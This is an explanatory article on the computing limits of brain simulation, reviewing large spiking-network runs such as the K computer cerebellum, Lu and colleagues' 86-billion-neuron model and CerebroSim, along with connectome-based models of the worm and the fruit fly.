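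For decades, computer chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their ability to move data, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while over the same interval the rate at which chips can read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, that makes arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and links 29 times.

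Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and could perform 41 trillion operations per second, which is about 0.24 bytes for each operation per second. El Capitan has about 0.003 bytes. The ten-billion-neuron model needs between 0.0075 and 0.05, so a machine with El Capitan's proportions would run out of memory well before it reached its maximum computing speed. By this measure, the Earth Simulator was better balanced for simulating brains, although it was far too small.

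Spike messages are too small to use network links efficiently. In *CerebroSim*, the average message was 357 bytes, and each of the program's nearly 300,000 processes sent messages to about 19,000 others on average. Network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. If sent separately, these messages would use only about 4.4 percent of a link's capacity.

The program therefore forwards spikes in stages, and each stop combines messages going the same way into larger packets. The model also includes biological delays, which average about 76 steps per connection, so a spike can travel through the network while the processors are still working on earlier steps. This approach made the whole program between 59 and 262 percent faster than it was with standard methods of communication.

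*CerebroSim* can also save memory by generating synapses from random numbers instead of storing them. It recreates the same synapses whenever a neuron fires by starting from the same seed. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. The method works only because the connections are random and never change. A connectome measured in a particular person has no seed to recreate it from, and a synapse changed by learning must be stored in its new state. A copy of a real brain would therefore need more memory than a random network of the same size.

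Even preparing a simulation involves moving a lot of data. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) notes that one GPU program originally had to transfer data from the computer's main memory to build its network. A later method builds the network directly in the GPU's memory.

### Computing only when something happens

If each neuron fires once per second, only one in 10,000 fires in any 0.1-millisecond step. A program that recomputes every synapse at every step uses nearly all its computation on synapses that no spike has reached. Event-driven computing updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computing needed for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude.

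The program can skip steps for some neurons as well. If a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron receives no input for t milliseconds, the difference between its voltage and its resting voltage shrinks to e<sup>−t/τ</sup> times its starting value, where τ is the time constant of the leak. The program can work this out in a single calculation when the next spike arrives. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations have no such shortcut, so the program must solve them in small steps. Event-driven programs also lose much of their advantage when many neurons fire at high rates, because keeping track of all the events takes time.

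Neuromorphic hardware builds this approach into the chip. An ordinary chip keeps its processor and memory apart and moves data between them for every calculation. The computer scientist John Backus named this the von Neumann bottleneck in 1978, as Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. A typical neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each with its own memory for the neurons and synapses it handles. The cores send one another spikes and do little between spikes.

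Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 111 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,000 in the brain. Nine such machines would provide ten billion neurons, but giving each of those neurons 1,000 synapses would take about 78.

A machine with more neurons doesn't necessarily have more synapses. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, a machine from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab that uses about as much power as a household. Its builders say it has more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. By those figures, it has nearly twice as many neurons as Hala Point but may have fewer synapses.

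Neuromorphic chips also restrict which models they can run. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that Intel's Loihi chips, the type in Hala Point, and IBM's TrueNorth limit the precision of synapses, the length of delays and the behavior of neurons. BrainScaleS-2, which has analog neuron circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip. A standard test model of one square millimeter of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, would need more than 2,000 of these chips. SpiNNaker, a British design, used 1-millisecond steps. With 0.1-millisecond steps, it first ran the same model 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after researchers redistributed the work to suit that model.

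### Keeping all the memory on the chip

To get the benefits of local memory in hardware that can run any model, Schöfmann and colleagues used Graphcore's IPUs, machine-learning chips in which every core has its own fast memory. In October 2026 they reported that four IPUs had simulated the square millimeter of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for the model. The previous record, about 20 times faster than real time, was set on a cluster of 35 boards with reprogrammable circuits. Researchers may have to redesign those circuits when they change the model.

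The method arranges the cores in a grid, with a row for each group of sending neurons and a column for each group of receiving neurons. The core where a row and a column cross stores the synapses from the row's group to the column's group. A spike therefore has to reach only the cores in its own row, and each of them has the synapses it needs in its own memory. Updating the neurons took less time than any other phase.

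Faster simulation matters most for learning, which can take hours or days. At 22.7 times real time, a day of brain activity takes about an hour to simulate. The researchers write that modelers would like to reach 100 times real time, which would cut that hour to under 15 minutes.

But this speed would be hard to keep in a large network. At 22.7 times real time, each step takes only 4.4 microseconds. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link of LineShine's network, so a signal could make about four hops per step. Going from four IPUs to eight slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time at best. Memory is also an obstacle, because 77,000 neurons needed at least four IPUs, and at the same ratio ten billion neurons would need about 520,000.

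### Energy compared with the brain's 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts and a leading supercomputer on tens of megawatts, but the two do different amounts of work. A fairer comparison is the energy used per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. Schöfmann and colleagues collected these figures, in nanojoules (billionths of a joule), for the square millimeter of cortex simulated on several kinds of hardware.

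| Hardware | Year | Speed compared with real time | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.0 | 601 |
| Two ordinary servers with two processors each | 2022 | 1.9 | 480 |
| One GPU | 2023 | 3.7 | 74 |
| 35 boards with reprogrammable circuits | 2023 | 20 | 48 |
| One newer reprogrammable chip | 2024 | 1.3 | 21, or 9 for the chip alone |
| Four IPUs | 2026 | 22.7 | 13 |

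These measurements don't all include the same parts. The IPU figure covers only the chips, while the figure for the 35 boards includes external memory. A neuromorphic design doesn't guarantee efficiency. SpiNNaker is neuromorphic and used the most energy of the machines in the table, but it is also the oldest, and much of the improvement since then came from better manufacturing.

Suppose the brain has 100 trillion synapses and each receives one spike per second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 100 trillion events per second gives 0.0002 nanojoules per event, so the IPUs use about 66,000 times as much. This ratio is proportional to the brain's firing rate, which is uncertain. It would be about 10,000 at Lennie's estimate for the cortex of 0.16 spikes per second, and about 260,000 at 4 per second, the top of the typical range in human recordings.

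This comparison probably favors the machine. The brain's 20 watts include everything it does to stay alive, while the IPU figure leaves out cooling and the computer that controls the chips. The simulated neurons also fired about 3.2 times a second. At one spike per second, the chips would spread their idle power over fewer events, so each event would take more energy.

Specialized hardware could narrow the gap. Intel says Hala Point draws at most 2,600 watts and performs up to 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is about 0.007 nanojoules per operation, some 34 times the brain's figure. A realistic model of cortex would probably use more energy per operation, because Intel's figure is a peak rate for simple 8-bit synapses.

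At the IPUs' 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, simulating ten billion neurons in real time, each with 1,000 synapses and firing once a second, would take about 130 kilowatts. Simulating the whole brain would take about 1.3 megawatts. Spreading the model over many more chips would probably raise both figures, but large data centers already use far more than 1.3 megawatts.

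## Simulations with tens of billions of neurons

At least four supercomputers have run networks with more than ten billion neurons, the number in the scale argument. Few of these runs involved movement. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) came closest to a direct test in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*. They simulated a cerebellum with about as many neurons as a person's and tested the model on a reflex eye movement.

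### The circuit behind a reflex eye movement

When the whole scene in front of a person drifts slowly to one side, the eyes follow it in a reflex called the optokinetic response, which reduces blur. The eyes don't keep up perfectly, so the image still moves a little across the retina. This remaining movement is called retinal slip.

The cerebellum helps control the reflex with nearly the same circuit repeated across its whole surface. Signals about the moving scene arrive through axons called mossy fibers, which excite granule cells. Each granule cell sends an axon toward the surface, where it forks to form a long, thin parallel fiber. The parallel fibers run through the branches of the Purkinje cells. One Purkinje cell can receive on the order of 100,000 of them, as Bogdan, Marcinnò and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum*.

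Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they connect to, which in this reflex are in the vestibular nucleus, a part of the brainstem that sends the command to move the eyes. When the Purkinje cells fire less, the vestibular cells fire more. In the same circuit, Golgi cells inhibit granule cells, and stellate and basket cells inhibit Purkinje cells.

The circuit learns through a separate input. Each Purkinje cell receives one climbing fiber, an axon from the inferior olive that signals retinal slip. If a parallel fiber is active just before the climbing fiber fires, the parallel fiber's synapse on the Purkinje cell weakens. The next time the scene moves in the same way, the Purkinje cell fires less at that moment, and the eyes move further.

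This works only if different granule cells are active at different moments. In the model, granule cells that received a constant input did not fire constantly. Random inhibition from the Golgi cells made them switch between bursts and silence, each at its own times. Yamaura and colleagues measured how quickly the set of active cells changed by averaging this quantity over time t:

Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>(t) z<sub>i</sub>(t + Δt) / √[Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>(t)² · Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>(t + Δt)²]

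Here z<sub>i</sub>(t) is the recent activity of granule cell i. The result is 1 if the pattern of activity is the same at both times and 0 if no cell is active at both. The result fell steadily as the gap Δt grew, so a Purkinje cell could in principle detect from its inputs how much time had passed.

### A cerebellum with 68 billion neurons

The researchers built the model from identical tiles, each representing one square millimeter of the cerebellum's surface. A tile has 819,200 granule cells, 4,096 stellate cells, 1,024 each of Purkinje, Golgi, basket and output cells, and one inferior olive cell. With one tile on each of the 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, the model had 68.6 billion neurons, 99 percent of them granule cells. All were point neurons, and they had 5.4 trillion synapses, about 79 per neuron. The model used about 0.8 petabytes of memory, or 12 kilobytes per neuron.

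At full size, the model took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so a minute would take almost ten hours. Each tile exchanges spikes only with nearby tiles, so adding tiles and nodes together does not increase the work per node. The time therefore stayed between 425 and 459 seconds as the number of nodes grew from 1,024 to 40,000. It was longer at full size because communication took 202 seconds instead of 48, perhaps because some neighboring tiles were on distant nodes.

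At rest, most simulated cell types fired at rates close to those in rodents. Purkinje cells, for example, fired 55 times a second, compared with 49 to 67 in the animals. But Golgi cells fired only once every ten seconds, whereas the lowest rate in the animal data was twice a second.

To simulate the reflex, the researchers fed in a signal that rose and fell smoothly, like the motion of a scene swinging from side to side. The Purkinje cells' firing rate varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, falling when the input rose. The vestibular cells showed the opposite pattern, with activity that rose and fell with the input. Recordings of Purkinje cells during the reflex have shown swings of 40 to 100 spikes per second in monkeys and mice, 20 to 100 in cats and 30 to 50 in rabbits.

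This test is easy to pass, because the animal ranges are wide and the researchers chose the constant current that kept the model's Purkinje cells firing. The model's output was a firing rate that would have moved the eyes, but the model did not include eyes. It also had no learning rule, and the researchers left out the retinal slip signal, so the model could not correct itself.

The wiring came from statistical rules based on animal anatomy, and some of the numbers were only approximate. The model had 1,024 Purkinje cells per square millimeter, compared with 330 to 650 in the measurements the researchers cite. Each Purkinje cell also had too few inputs. Even if every synapse in the model ended on a Purkinje cell, each cell would have about 63,000, and the model's connection rules place most synapses elsewhere. Bogdan and colleagues add that the software relies on the assumption that cells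 communicate mostly locally, which may not hold in real tissue. Their own model of a piece of mouse cerebellum, run on the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker, gave each Purkinje cell almost 29,000 inputs but had only 97,000 neurons.

It is also unclear how many neurons took part in the reflex test. Yamaura and colleagues give the 578-fold slowdown for resting activity and do not state the size of the network that performed the reflex. Their graphs of the reflex show averages over 1,024 Purkinje cells and 1,024 vestibular cells, and a single tile contains 1,024 Purkinje cells.

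Still, the K computer simulated far more than ten billion neurons, in the part of the brain that holds most of the neurons a movement could involve. This refutes the second step of the scale argument, as long as point neurons count as "neuron-like units". The K computer was also already old, and it shut down in August 2019, before the paper appeared.

### The same reflex with a million neurons

Yamazaki had already simulated the reflex on a much smaller scale in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016). That model used about 1.05 million neurons, nearly all of them granule cells, to represent one cubic millimeter of a cat's cerebellum. The model had only 16 Purkinje cells and a single vestibular cell, whose firing rate was the output. It ran in real time on two consumer graphics cards with four GPUs in total.

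Unlike the larger model, this one could learn. In animals, an hour of watching a moving pattern strengthens the reflex, but most of the improvement disappears within a day. If the training is repeated daily, a lasting improvement builds up over about a week. Gosui and Yamazaki simulated five days, each with one hour of training and 23 hours of rest, and got the same result.

Their explanation is that the memory forms in one place and moves to another. Training weakens the synapses between parallel fibers and Purkinje cells, and this change fades over several hours. While it lasts, the Purkinje cells inhibit the vestibular cell less, which strengthens the synapses between the mossy fibers and the vestibular cell. The model uses a simple equation for this second change:

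τ<sub>v</sub> dv/dt = 1 − w

Here w is the average strength of the parallel-fiber synapses, with a normal value of 1, and v is the strength of the mossy-fiber synapses. The constant τ<sub>v</sub> sets how fast v changes. After training, w is below 1, so v keeps growing even while the animal rests. When w returns to 1, v stops growing and stays at the value it has reached.

The experiment was possible because the simulation ran in roughly real time, taking about five days to simulate five days. The model with 68 billion neurons ran 578 times slower than real time and would have needed nearly eight years, so it could not have been used for the same experiment even if it had been able to learn.

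The larger model had about 65,000 times as many neurons, but the smaller one reproduced more of the reflex. The extra neurons were more copies of the same circuit. Mice have this reflex with about 70 million neurons in their whole brain, and young zebrafish have it with only about 100,000. Following a drifting scene therefore does not require all 69 billion neurons in the human cerebellum.

Yamaura and colleagues argue that even a simple reflex involves many of the cerebellum's modules, and that more complex tasks involve large parts of the cerebellum and the cortex together. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to build large models, but neither study tested whether size improves performance. Researchers could test this by running the learning model with 1, 100 and 10,000 tiles and checking whether the larger versions follow the scene more accurately or are less affected by noise.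 The small model also had an easier task than an animal does, because its error signal followed a fixed pattern, whereas an animal's retinal slip shrinks as the reflex improves.

### A whole brain fitted to one person's scans

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion point neurons, as many as in a whole human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30.

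The model's layout came from scans of one author's brain. The researchers divided the brain into 23,863 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its gray matter. A voxel in the cortex had about 830,000 neurons on average. To connect the voxels, they used a type of scan that follows the movement of water along bundles of axons. They used it to work out the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another, and the computer drew the individual connections at random from those probabilities. This type of scan can't show which way signals travel along a bundle.

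The researchers gave each neuron an average of 100 inputs in the cerebellum and 1,000 elsewhere, which comes to about 24 trillion synapses, only half the reported total. They may have counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor.

Next, they fitted the model to brain activity. Functional scans measure blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after the neurons in an area become more active. For each voxel, the researchers converted the simulated firing rate into a predicted oxygen signal and compared it with the real one. They then corrected the strength of that voxel's synapses, and did the same again after each new scan. In simplified form,

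new strength = old strength + K × (measured signal − predicted signal),

where K is larger when the model's predictions are uncertain and smaller when the measurements are noisy.

With the person at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The high correlation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had used the same signals to correct the model, which had many adjustable values. Lu and colleagues themselves write that fitting these signals is of limited use for judging the model's value to neuroscience.

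The researchers fitted the model using a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, then used the results to set up the full network of 86 billion neurons. They report that larger networks built this way gave highly consistent signals. If so, researchers can't use a blood-oxygen scan to tell a model with 86 billion neurons from one with 430 times fewer, and the good fit is not evidence that the full number matters. The smaller version was also a practical choice. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes large spiking models as poorly suited to fitting individual people, because that involves running them repeatedly with different settings.

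Lu and colleagues also tested the model on a task in which one of them looked at 30 pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers worked out what input would reproduce the real activity of the primary visual area, fed that input into the same area of the model instead of showing it the pictures, and let the activity spread. The average correlation with the real signals was 0.98 in the visual area, where the researchers had fitted the input, but 0.53 across the whole brain and only 0.35 in the brainstem.

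They then used the simulated activity to predict the ratings. The predictions correlated with the person's actual ratings at 0.575, accounting for about a third of the variation. Some of this accuracy may come from the real brain rather than the simulation, because the activity fed into the model came from the same person looking at the same pictures. The task also involved no simulated movement.

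In their commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) call this the first simulation of its scale to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task. They also write that the experiments "paint the brain in broad strokes". They estimate that the model has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, though the share would be nearly half by the estimate of 100 trillion connections in the brain. They expect that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons, not synapses, the most demanding part to simulate.

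### RIKEN, JUPITER and CerebroSim

The Japanese research institute RIKEN has worked on such simulations for more than a decade. RIKEN (2013) announced that a team led by the physicist Markus Diesmann had used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times as long as real time. The neurons were connected at random, and the team wanted to test its software, not to learn about the brain.

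The institute's later machine, Fugaku, has run a much larger network. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026), a set of slides about an exhibition at Expo 2025 in Osaka, has a heading about a simulation of 86 billion neurons, but the result beneath it is for 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses in the cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The researchers presented this result at a conference in 2022. The network reproduced two of the brain's resting rhythms, beta and gamma waves, but RIKEN doesn't report any task it performed or how its speed compared with real time.

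Claims about the German supercomputer JUPITER go further beyond the evidence. Researchers had estimated that a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections would fit on the machine, but they had not run it. Tangermann nevertheless reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that they showed it could run.

The estimate comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, from December 2025. The largest network run for the paper had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The claim about JUPITER is for a network with about 90 times as many neurons.

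To find out whether larger networks would fit, the researchers had four GPUs build their parts of a network as if thousands of other GPUs were present, and measured the time and memory this took. This was possible because each GPU builds its part without exchanging data with the others. The test is good evidence that Leonardo could hold a much larger network, and the researchers extrapolated from it to JUPITER, which has newer GPUs with more memory. But no spikes traveled through these partial networks, so the test can't show how fast such a large network would run, which depends on communication between the GPUs.

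*CerebroSim* simulated a network the size of a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Lu and colleagues report. Its layout also came from brain scans, with random connections between individual neurons. *CerebroSim* reports computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but not how long a period of brain activity they covered, so its slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

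The biological results are limited. The researchers simulated a healthy brain at rest and one with epilepsy, and they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from a part of the cortex that handles touch, or about one neuron in 15 million. The neurons' firing was steady in the healthy version and more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. The researchers did not compare either version with recordings from a patient, and the model performed no task. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional scans.

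### Detail instead of size

Other researchers have used a similar amount of hardware to simulate fewer neurons in more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku. The model has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and it represents each neuron as a compartment model. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the data on cell types and connections between regions.

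According to *CerebroSim*, the simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, which works out to about 62 neurons per node. *CerebroSim* had about 4.7 million neurons per node. LineShine's nodes are roughly 40 to 50 times as fast as Fugaku's, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference. The comparison is rough because neither project's slowdown is known, but it gives an idea of how much computing power the added detail requires.

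Researchers can use the mouse model to study questions that they cannot study with a network of point neurons, such as what happens when a disease damages one part of a cell. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, said the work showed that much larger models are achievable. The announcement does not report any behavior produced by the model. A mouse cortex alone could not produce a normal movement, which also depends on the cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord.

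### Comparing the runs

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Slowdown | Behavior tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosui and Yamazaki | 1.05 million | not stated | point | rules from cat anatomy | 1 | eye reflex, with learning |
| The University of Electro-Communications, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | compartment | mouse cell and connection data | not stated | none |
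| *Scalable Construction*, largest run | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point | random | shown only in a graph | none |
| RIKEN, K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | random | 2,400 | none |
| RIKEN, Fugaku | 45 billion | 35 trillion | not stated | not stated | not stated | none; resting rhythms |
| Yamaura and colleagues | 68.6 billion | 5.4 trillion | point | rules from animal anatomy | 578 (at rest) | eye reflex, without learning |
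| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | one person's scans, with random detail | 65–119 | rating pictures |
| *CerebroSim* | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | scans, with random detail | unknown | none |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how large these simulations are. The K computer ran both the 1.73 billion neurons of 2013 and the 68.6 billion of 2020, but the earlier network had almost twice as many synapses. For each simulated second, the earlier simulation took about 230 seconds of computing per trillion synapses, and the later one took about 107. So the later simulation had 40 times as many neurons mainly because most of them were granule cells of the cerebellum, which have few inputs.

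Only the smallest run in the table could learn. None of the runs with more than a billion neurons is reported to have used compartment models, and none used a map of real synapses. The only two that simulated any part of a movement were models of the cerebellum, and neither simulated anything beyond the signal that would have moved the eyes.

### A simulation the size of a brain

Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself. Tangermann quotes him as saying, "We can't actually build brains."

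The whole-brain model of Lu and colleagues has 23,863 voxels, so there are about 569 million ways to pick a sending and a receiving voxel. The scans showed a connection for only 0.72 percent of these pairs, or about 4 million. The model used one number for each of those pairs to generate tens of trillions of long-range synapses, so each number set the odds for several million synapses. Two people could have the same scan results and entirely different connections between individual neurons. If a skill or a memory depends on those connections, the model has no more of the scanned author's skills and memories than any other random network with the same averages.

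Diesmann, who now leads the JUPITER project, still sees a reason to build large networks. He told New Scientist that they "can do qualitatively different things than small ones." One reason is that reducing the number of inputs to a neuron can make its total input much noisier. Suppose a neuron has N inputs, each of which fires at random r times a second and has strength J. The average total input per second is NJr, and its variance is NJ²r. If a modeler saves memory by cutting N from 10,000 to 1,000 and makes each synapse ten times stronger, the average stays the same but the variance rises tenfold, which may change how the whole network behaves.

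But this is an argument for giving each neuron its full number of inputs, which does not take billions of neurons. A square millimeter of cortex has roughly 100,000 neurons, enough to give each one 10,000 different inputs. In this respect, the brain-sized networks are less realistic than some small ones. Lu and colleagues gave each cortical neuron 1,000 inputs and list this as a limitation of their model, since the real number may be as high as 10,000. Larger networks are still needed to study how distant regions work together, which may be what Diesmann had in mind.

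Under Nowotny's distinction, a simulation the size of a brain is enough to refute the scale argument, even with random wiring. Refuting the copy argument requires a simulation of a brain, and none of these runs is close to being one. According to RIKEN's slides, simulations of a whole mouse brain will be feasible by 2030 and those of non-human primate brains by 2040, and simulating a human brain will then take about ten times more computing power. But faster computers alone will not produce a copy, which also requires a map of the synapses in a particular brain. Researchers have complete maps only for much smaller animals.

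## Small animals whose wiring has been measured

Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly. Both nervous systems are small enough to copy on modest hardware, and the copies already reproduce some reflexes, rhythms and commands. But in a test published in November 2026, the fly's wiring could not make a simulated body walk without an added controller.

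### Making a connectome

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. For a map of a male fly, one AI model smoothed over the small gaps between slices and another traced the neurons by filling in the space inside their membranes, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

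People then proofread the result. The software can lose an axon between slices and record one neuron as two, or follow a neighboring axon by mistake and record two neurons as a single cell with the synapses of both.

Mapping the wiring of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex took more than 150 scientists seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. They cut the tissue into 25,000 slices, found 523 million synapses and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. The block contains about 120,000 neurons, and proofreaders have so far worked on only a small fraction of them, as Zanichelli and colleagues note.

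Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, for the first worm connectome, to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain. Proofreaders have finished checking 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

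### A worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student at the same institute, recalls in International Business Times that the team bought a giant computer for the job, realized after about two years that it was far too weak, and traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints.

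The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions with muscles. It combined images from several worms, but later maps showed that wiring differs between individuals. In two worms of the same age and sex, largely the same neurons touch each other, but up to 40 or 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ.

Although this map has existed for four decades, nobody has a full working copy of the worm. The OpenWorm project, launched in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals pass only from its nervous system to its body. In BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, what the body senses also feeds back to the neurons. The model represents 136 of the worm's neurons as compartment models with 14 types of ion channel, and they control a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, much as a real one does.

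The wiring alone did not produce this behavior. The BAAIWorm team also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and it checked its neuron models against electrical recordings for only five representative neurons. The model reproduces only the zigzag, while real worms also reverse, sleep, search for food and learn which smells accompany food. Zanichelli and colleagues write that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, although the animal has more than 300.

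In 2023, Randi and colleagues tested the map directly by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recording how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with.

### Why the same wiring can behave differently

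Even without such molecules, a connectome would leave a lot open, because it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strongly each one acts. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and let x and y be their activity:

τ dx/dt = −x + wy

τ dy/dt = −y + wx

Here τ sets how quickly a neuron's activity fades without input, and w is the number of synapses in each direction times the strength of each. Adding the equations gives τ ds/dt = −(1 − w)s for the total activity s = x + y. If w is below 1, the total fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w).

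If τ is 20 milliseconds and each neuron has ten synapses onto the other, the same connectome can produce three different behaviors, depending on the strength of each synapse. With a strength of 0.05, w is 0.5 and the activity fades with a time constant of 40 milliseconds. With a strength of 0.099, w is 0.99 and the time constant is two seconds, long enough for a brief memory. With a strength of 0.15, w is 1.5 and the activity grows until something else stops it.

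Researchers can narrow down the connection strengths by recording neural activity, but this takes a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from how quickly errors fell as the training data grew, that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

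### A fly brain that responds to sugar

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu's point-neuron model, whose equations appeared earlier, uses this map. Software predicts from the microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

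Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and observed which other neurons fired. The model predicted which cells respond to taste and which trigger feeding, and it also identified neurons that drive grooming. Experiments in real flies confirmed most of the predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. In the model, sugar also activates the motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, but this counts for less than the predictions about the cells in between, because the team had chosen the strength of a synapse to produce that result.

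This is good evidence that wiring can explain a lot about a short pathway from a sense to a muscle, but weaker evidence about the whole brain, because the sugar test activates only about 0.3 percent of the neurons.

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) also ran the whole model on 12 of Intel's neuromorphic (brain-like) chips. Simulating one second of the sugar test took the chips 0.054 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for a standard program on a conventional computer. The advantage shrank when more neurons were active. At an average of 40 spikes per second across the whole network, the chips took 5.8 seconds and the program took 14.

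Some of the fly's neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, too many to store in the memory beside each processor on the chips. The researchers let inputs of equal strength share one entry in memory, which reduced the largest number of entries for a neuron to 165. This method works only while the strengths stay fixed, so this simulated fly can't learn. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons on average, though Intel designed it for up to a million. At that density, ten billion neurons would need about 870,000 chips.

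### Giving the fly a body

A fly needs its nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord, to move its legs and wings. Two newer connectomes include both the brain and the nerve cord. One is from a female, and the other, which the Janelia Research Campus and Google mapped and released in 2025, is from a male. Researchers can now follow a path from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron in a single animal.

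These maps still contain errors. In the female map, the neurons that encode odors for learning have about 37 outgoing connections each, but an earlier map of another fly's brain showed about 200. The software probably missed many of the synapses in the female map.

The best-known attempt to join a fly brain to a body came from Eon Systems, which hopes to copy human brains. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Futurism quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as describing "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics."

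Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that virtual food and dust activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. A program then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. The program passes the commands to controllers that move the body's 87 joints, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The team decided by hand how strongly each chosen neuron should affect speed or turning, and the controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The model's visual system was running but had little effect on the virtual fly's behavior.

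In this fly, the connectome helped determine when to turn, groom or eat, while the coordination of the legs came from training. Eon Systems writes that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behavior. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, said the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly."

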